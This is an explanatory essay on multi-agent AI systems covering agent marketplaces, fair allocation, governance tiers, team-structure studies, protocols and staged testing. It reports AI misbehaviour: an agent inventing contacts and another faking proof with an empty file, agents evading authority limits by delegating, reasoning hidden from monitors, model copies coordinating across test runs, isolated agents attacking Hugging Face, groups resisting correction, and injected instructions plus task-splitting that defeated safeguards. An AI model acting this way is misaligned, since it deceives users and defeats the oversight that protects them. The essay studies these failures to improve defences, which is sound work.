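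*Magentic Marketplace* reports that all the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so response speed mattered 10 to 30 times as much as quality. An assistant that accepts the first offer gains nothing from having more options. If ten businesses respond equally fast on average, it has a 10% chance of getting the best one, and with a hundred the chance falls to 1%. Businesses then have more reason to invest in fast replies than in better products, much like the traders who paid for a faster cable to Chicago.

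Like Elena's agent, the assistant mistakenly made a final decision before the relevant messages had arrived. A marketplace could hold all offers until a fixed time and deliver them together in random order, as a batch auction does with trades. This would remove the reward for speed but not help an assistant that cannot compare offers or that a seller can mislead. InfoQ's *AI Agents Fail Manipulation Tests in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace Simulation* (2025) reports that the agents were also vulnerable to manipulation.

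### Unequal agents in an office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded people's real belongings on their behalf. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting their users. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

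Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know which copy was real or how the copies differed.

People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. This is good evidence that Opus gave people an advantage, because people were randomly assigned a model and the price comparison used the same items.

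The weaker agents' users did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for Opus users. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. With so few people, the survey could have missed a real preference, but a complaints process would be a poor way to detect such a disadvantage.

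Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices those users had asked for. In this market, at least, users could not make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, so the gap between users with stronger and weaker models could be wider among strangers with more at stake.

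### How loyal should an agent be?

In a sale, one user's gain on the price is the other's loss, so a loyal agent mainly changes who gets the money, as long as the deal still happens. With a shared budget, a loyal agent can reduce the total benefit to users. Suppose a job is worth 1 to Omar, and the same tokens would be worth 5 to Nadia. If Omar's agent gives other users' benefits a weight of w, it gives up the tokens when 5w is more than 1, which is any weight above 0.2. A small weight on other users' benefits would resolve many such cases.

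The 1 and the 5 are hard to know. If agents rank jobs by what users say about them, each user gains by exaggerating. Omar could call his routine tests critical, and an honest colleague would lose out. The leader and the shared agent did well in the token-budget scenarios partly because the scripted users told the truth. It is safer to use priorities that don't depend on each user's claims, such as the release manager's order.

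This is one reason the person or organisation responsible for the resource should decide who gets it. The clinic's procedure, for example, allocates urgent slots by medical need, regardless of how hard anyone pushes. If users set the rule separately, each would want an agent that pushed harder than the others. Developers can still set limits that apply everywhere. An agent should not invent facts about people, cancel a stranger's work without notice, or join other sellers' agents in keeping prices high. Within those limits, an agent can argue fully for its user but should not decide who gets the resource.

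The responsible person also has to choose between a high total and an even result. Paliskara and colleagues measured evenness with the *Jain index*:

(x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the results of the n users. The index is 1 if all users do equally well and 1/n if one user gets everything. In the plan above, Nadia gets 100% of the value she could have had, Viktor about 82%, and Omar and Rosa nothing, so the index is 0.49. Rosa may not mind waiting until Friday, but if the same rule put her last every night, she would have good reason to object. Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did.

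### One neutral agent or one each?

A shared agent sees every request at once, has no other agents to wait for, and gives no user a better negotiator than the others have. The results in *Worse Together* strongly support using one for people who broadly trust each other and have little to hide, such as colleagues ordering dinner.

The case for a shared agent is weaker when users have secrets or different rights. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* points out that such an agent must handle private information, distinct roles and conflicting aims. In its tests, summarised in *Muses-Bench*, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 85.6%, and no model exceeded 64.8% at arranging meetings. Grok-3-Mini protected privacy 99.6% of the time but scored only 60.1% for usefulness. These models are no longer the best available, but the conflict between sharing information and protecting it remains.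 A shared agent can also act on the wrong person's authority. *μ-Bench* (2026) tests voice assistants that serve several people at once, and notes that their software tools accept the agent's statement of who made a request without checking it. The assistant can therefore produce the right result using permissions the requester lacks.

In a sale or a legal dispute, giving each side its own agent is also a safeguard, because a buyer cannot easily check that a shared agent is neutral. But this protection is limited if one company supplies agents of different quality, as in Project Deal, where Haiku users got worse deals.

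The two can be combined. Each user's agent keeps private notes and states what its user needs and would give up, and a neutral agent divides the resource under a published rule. On the token budget, teams with a leader worked roughly this way, but they still did worse than the shared agent when there were sixteen users. Someone must also have the authority to appoint the neutral agent. Friends booking a holiday have no release manager to do this, and agents that meet on the open internet may have no common authority. A platform can still require agents to read their messages before they commit, and stop them from changing another person's items without permission.

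## How builders of multi-agent systems design and test today

Rules for a group of agents help only if somebody has the power to set and enforce them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems of language-model agents by who has that power. They wrote the report at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for the Australian government, which published it that August.

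### Three tiers

The tiers differ in the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that meet:

- *Singular governance:* one organisation controls every agent, as when an insurer's own agents process its claims.
- *Federated governance:* several organisations run agents under rules that they have agreed on or that a platform has set, as in an online marketplace.
- *Open environments:* agents deal with strangers on the internet, and no authority governs them all.

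The biggest change comes when a second organisation joins. A company that owns all the agents can change any of them and read every log, but in a shared system it can do this only with its own agents. An "organisation" can also be a department or a team, so two agents in the same company may be in the second tier. Companies can also misjudge their tier. For example, an insurer may think its system involves only its own agents, even though customers can use AI assistants to make claims.

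| Tier | What can go wrong between agents | What can go wrong in supervising them | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Misread messages, spreading errors, false agreement, leaks of private data | Untraceable faults, agents exceeding their authority, overloaded reviewers | That organisation |
| Several organisations with shared rules | All of these, plus deceptive bargaining, collusion, overuse of shared resources, spreading malicious instructions, unstable markets | Logs that stop at each organisation's boundary, unauthorised deals, no view of the whole system | Each organisation for its own agents, and the agreement or platform for the rest |
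| Open environment | All of these, with unknown partners | No common authority | Each organisation for its own agents, and voluntary standards |

The institute's earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), covered only the first tier. Reid and colleagues concentrated on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones because they judged that most of the risk to organisations then came from agents' limited abilities. A year later, deception and collusion had become a substantial part of the institute's analysis.

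### Inside one organisation

Many failures begin with an incomplete message. In one of the 2026 report's examples, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in one sentence, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, since most travellers are. It books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the empty fields for departure airport and cabin class would prompt the booking agent to ask.

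Reid and colleagues consider such *structured handoffs* one of the most effective technical measures. They cite a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which identified 14 kinds of failure. About one failure in three came from miscoordination between agents, such as withholding information, not asking for clarification, or drifting away from the task. Even if structured handoffs turned all of these failures into successes, a team that fails at 60% of its tasks would still fail at about 40%.

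A well-formed message can also contain a false statement. In 2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked a Claude agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label showing who had created the file and from what source would have helped.

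Using models from different companies did not stop the error from spreading in the Village. Different models may also make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models choosing independently among three equally likely wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

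Human review also has limits. If 20 agents each request 30 approvals an hour, one reviewer has six seconds for each request. Reid and colleagues recommend handling low-risk, reversible actions automatically and slowing the agents down when reviewers are overloaded. The company can add known errors to the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch, since an approval rate alone would not distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

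Agents can get round limits on their own authority by asking another agent to act for them. Suppose one agent is not allowed to issue refunds but can message another that is. If the second agent treats every message from inside the company as an authorised order, the limit on the first has no effect. The system should therefore check the authority behind each sensitive action when it happens. Shutting down an agent should also stop any agents it has started, or they may keep running unsupervised.

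Managers need to understand why agents acted as they did, and for now they can often read a model's written reasoning. That reasoning imperfectly reflects what drives the model, and further training could make it harder to read. If developers reward an agent for reasoning that looks safe to a monitor, the agent may learn to hide what the monitor would catch. Reid and colleagues advise against using monitors' scores in training, but they consider keeping reasoning readable an open problem because a company that buys a model cannot control how its developer trains it.

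The report lists possible controls but gives no measurements of how much most of them help. A builder still has to test each one, as Paliskara and colleagues did when they blocked orders from agents with unread messages.

### What companies run

Most companies do not yet face the situations that most worry Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They found that companies rarely connect agents deliberately. The main exception is coding tools, which often start several worker agents for parts of a job. Otherwise, agents working for different employees mostly interact by accident, through a shared document or calendar.

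Customer-facing systems sometimes include several agents, but the agents usually work in sequence. One agent decides what kind of question a customer has, then hands the whole conversation to a specialist agent. Only one agent is active at a time, and the specialist sees everything the first one saw, so there is little room for misunderstanding. These consultations suggest that builders avoid many group failures by allowing very little interaction, though the consultations were not a representative survey.

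Existing approval procedures also keep agents narrow. A risk assessor normally asks for a list of everything a system will do, and nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent. Reid and colleagues suggest two alternatives, though they don't claim to have solved the problem. The organisation could approve each of the agent's plans, or gradually widen the agent's duties as evidence of good work accumulates. The second approach resembles how organisations treat apprentices, except that an agent cannot be held to account for its mistakes as an apprentice can.

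### One agent, an orchestrator or peers

For builders who do want several agents, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured when a team does better than one agent. The study, led by researchers at Google, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- *Independent agents* work separately, and a final step joins their results without checking them.
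- *An orchestrator* checks the other agents' results before it combines them.
- *Peers* exchange messages directly and try to agree.
- *A hybrid team* has an orchestrator and some direct messages between workers.

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, covering 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. All structures had the same tools and the same limit on total steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table shows the change in success rate relative to the single agent, averaged over the models.

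| Task | Success of one agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The 80.8% gain is relative, as success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Financial analysis suits a team because several agents can research different sources at the same time, while a single agent went through news and company filings one after another and covered too little. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. In the team, an orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent was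 necessary, because looking up the recipe took a moment and every agent could already see the inventory.

A builder who finds such a subagent should merge its work back into one agent. A separate agent makes sense when it can work in parallel, needs different permissions, or provides a check that the first agent cannot, but not just because it has a different job title. Reid and colleagues advise builders to consider first whether a fixed sequence of model calls would be enough, without any autonomous agent.

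Coordination also adds substantial overhead. Relative to a single agent, Kim and colleagues measured overhead of 58% for independent agents, 263% for peers, 285% for teams with an orchestrator and 515% for hybrid teams. Despite the extra overhead, hybrid teams gained 73.1% on the financial task, slightly less than peers or teams with an orchestrator.

### How much do errors grow?

The study estimated, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work coordination failures caused. By this measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator, which could catch mistakes before combining the results. This does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

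A more direct measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's. By this measure, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often overall, though the ratio varies considerably by task. Independent teams failed at 83.0% of the Minecraft tasks, compared with 43.2% for one agent, a ratio of 1.92. On financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator failed 36.9% of the time, compared with 65.1% for one agent, a ratio of 0.57. Both measures show an advantage from checking work before combining it, but the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 greatly overstates its effect on the final answers.

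Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain and coordination still adds overhead. On software repairs, where most of the single agents were above this level, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent. On the office tasks, however, peers improved on a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. A team may therefore still help above the threshold, but it should be tested carefully.

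Their formula for predicting success explained only about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. It was much better for choosing a structure, and correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the held-out combinations. The software and command-line benchmarks had only 20 tasks each, and the models are now at least about a year old. If single agents keep improving, fewer tasks will fall in the range where teams helped most, though builders will also give agents harder tasks.

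The best team size is less clear. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, on application-development tasks, the number of tokens each agent used fell as the team grew to about eight and then rose. Total use, however, kept rising. For example, if four agents use 100,000 tokens each and eight use 80,000 each, the larger team uses 640,000 tokens instead of 400,000. The extra agents are worth adding only if they produce a better application or finish it sooner.

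### What protocols settle between organisations

A company that controls all its agents can define every form they use. Agents from different companies need a shared *protocol*, a technical standard for finding each other, proving who they are and exchanging messages. Parts of such a standard already exist. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The shop and the banks can tell that an agent made the purchase, but they cannot tell from that alone whether the customer wanted it.

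A shared message format does not guarantee a shared meaning either. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders coffee with the quantity 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July, even though both have the same valid record. To prevent this, the companies must agree on units and date formats as well as fields. The agents could also confirm the deal before it becomes binding, but the confirmation has to spell out "18 bags" and "7 March", because repeating the original fields would not reveal the misunderstanding.

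Knowing who sent a message does not make it safe to obey. Over 72 hours on Moltbook, the social network for agents, researchers counted 506 attempts to plant instructions for other agents. A verified identity makes it easier to find a culprit afterwards, but the receiving agent still has to treat instructions in a message as information, not as orders. Reid and colleagues recommend having an agent without any permissions read and rephrase outside material, so that a successful manipulation can do less harm.

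Protocols also don't define fair dealing. An agent can follow the correct format and still exaggerate its needs or promise work it will not do. A record of past conduct could discourage this, but only if the agent cannot return under a new name. The companies therefore need rules of conduct, in a contract or in the platform's terms, and a way to enforce them.

Redress is hard because agents can make deals much faster than people can undo them. In another of the report's examples, a company mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it agrees to pay more than the new limit. Checking again before the final commitment would prevent this. If that check fails, a cooling-off period gives the company time to cancel before the supplier ships anything. Beyond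 that, the company needs a named arbitrator and records that both sides trust.

Wikipedia's bot approval process combines several of these elements, since every bot has a known owner and administrators can block it. No comparable body oversees agents on the open internet. Identity systems from different suppliers may not work together, and Reid and colleagues note that no institution has clear responsibility for connecting them. Until that changes, a company can safely deal with unknown agents only by severely limiting what its own agents can do, which makes them less useful.

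### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues recommended in 2025 that organisations test agents in steps, each with a little more potential for harm, and compare evidence from several methods. The 2026 report adds that a test should cover the whole system in the form in which people will use it. Together with the cross-play tests described earlier, this advice suggests five stages:

1. *Single agents.* Check that each agent can do its job, stays within its permissions and asks for help when instructions are unclear.
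2. *Pairs.* Test each agent with copies of itself, with the other agents in the system and with unfamiliar ones. Look for misread messages and for agents that obey orders they should question.
3. *Populations in simulation.* Run the complete system for long enough for habits, queues and feedback to develop. Delay messages, corrupt results and switch agents off, then see whether the others contain the fault or spread it.
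4. *Limited release.* Start with few agents and actions that people can reverse. Add more only when the controls have worked.
5. *Monitoring the group.* Keep measuring how the agents behave together after release, because their partners and tasks will change.

The first two stages cannot replace the third. If designs can repeat, ten agent designs can form 55 different pairs but 2,002 different groups of five. Nobody can test every group, so developers must choose the most likely and the most dangerous ones. They also have to repeat each test, since the same starting conditions can lead to different results. If a group blocks its own work in 2% of runs, 50 runs have a 36% chance of missing the problem. Developers need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

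Other companies' agents are harder to include in tests. A company can simulate them with copies of its own, but the real agents may bargain differently or misread different things. Reid and colleagues propose shared test environments in which several organisations enter their agents, and they list the lack of good ones as an open problem. A shared environment would also need to reward participants for different results, because collusion and deceptive bargaining do not arise when everyone wants the same thing.

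The last stage requires measures that no single agent's log provides. Suppose 100 purchasing agents all follow their instructions, and 80 of them switch to the same supplier in the same minute. Each log would show a sensible purchase, even though the combined orders could empty that supplier's warehouse. A monitor could track how many agents make the same choice at once, how often they undo each other's work, and how long requests wait. If any of these measures rose above a set level, the platform could slow the agents down, much as circuit breakers pause trading on a stock market.

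Companies could learn from each other's failures, but they have little reason to publish them. Public databases mainly record dramatic incidents that have already done harm. The minor failures that companies find and fix internally would be more useful for choosing tests, and Reid and colleagues know of no database that collects them.

### What laboratories report

AI laboratories usually describe their tests in a *system card*, a document published with a new model. In a blog post, Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. He says the card for Claude Opus 5 includes some basic tests of multi-agent capabilities, and that the only other multi-agent test in system cards is Vending Bench Arena, the simulated business contest. His post gives a specialist's judgement rather than the results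 of a systematic survey.

The Opus 5 tests are a start, but they measure only abilities. A group of agents that can divide a programming job well may also be able to divide up a market, and a test of ability does not show when it would do so. Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 observed how agents behaved when their tasks conflicted. These experiments belong to the third stage, but Anthropic published them separately from its system cards.

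Even a test of one agent may accidentally include others. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. A laboratory that reports how a model behaves alone therefore has to check that the model had no contact with other agents.

Monitoring also often covers only individual agents. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had divided an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless and given them to different Claude agents. The safeguards checked each task separately and did not detect the campaign. Anderson cites research confirming that monitoring each agent's actions separately fails against this method. A monitor that compared the tasks of related agents would have a better chance, but would have to process far more material.

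### Better agents or better rules?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face. One response is to focus on the individual models. A commenter in the forum discussion *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* argues that every agent involved cared more about its goal than about the law or the damage, so group dynamics are not needed to explain the attack.

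The commenter had no special knowledge of the incident, but the argument is persuasive. Isolation was a rule of the environment, and it failed. A capable agent that wants to get around a rule may eventually find a way. But an agent that does not want to harm others needs no barrier, and it keeps that disposition where nobody enforces any rules.

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue for working on the shared environment as well. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with a full catch. If those ten face no consequences, more captains will probably ignore the next warning. Training most agents to behave well can fail in the same way, because the well-behaved ones lose business to the rest.

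A rule can change this without making captains less selfish. If ignoring the warning earns a captain $1,000 but carries a one-in-four chance of a $5,000 fine, the expected fine is $1,250, so even a selfish captain does better to turn back. Rules can also deal with agents that someone built to misbehave, which better training at the large laboratories cannot.

Agents that behave well individually may still behave badly as a group. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each agent in it does. He also cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of agents often behaved more unethically than the same model did alone.

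The two sides partly agree. Bariach and Law accept that training safe agents remains essential and makes the whole environment safer, but they want equally serious investment in the conditions under which agents meet. The July incident does not settle how to divide effort between the two. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more inclined to defer to other agents. If so, the cause was how the company trained each model, but a test of one agent working alone would probably have missed it.

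Where effort helps most depends largely on who controls the models and the rules. A company that runs all its agents can change both, and changing a permission is usually quicker than retraining a model. A marketplace cannot retrain its sellers' agents, so it has to rely on rules. On the open internet, developers have to rely on influencing how their own models treat strangers, because nobody can fine an agent whose owner is unknown.
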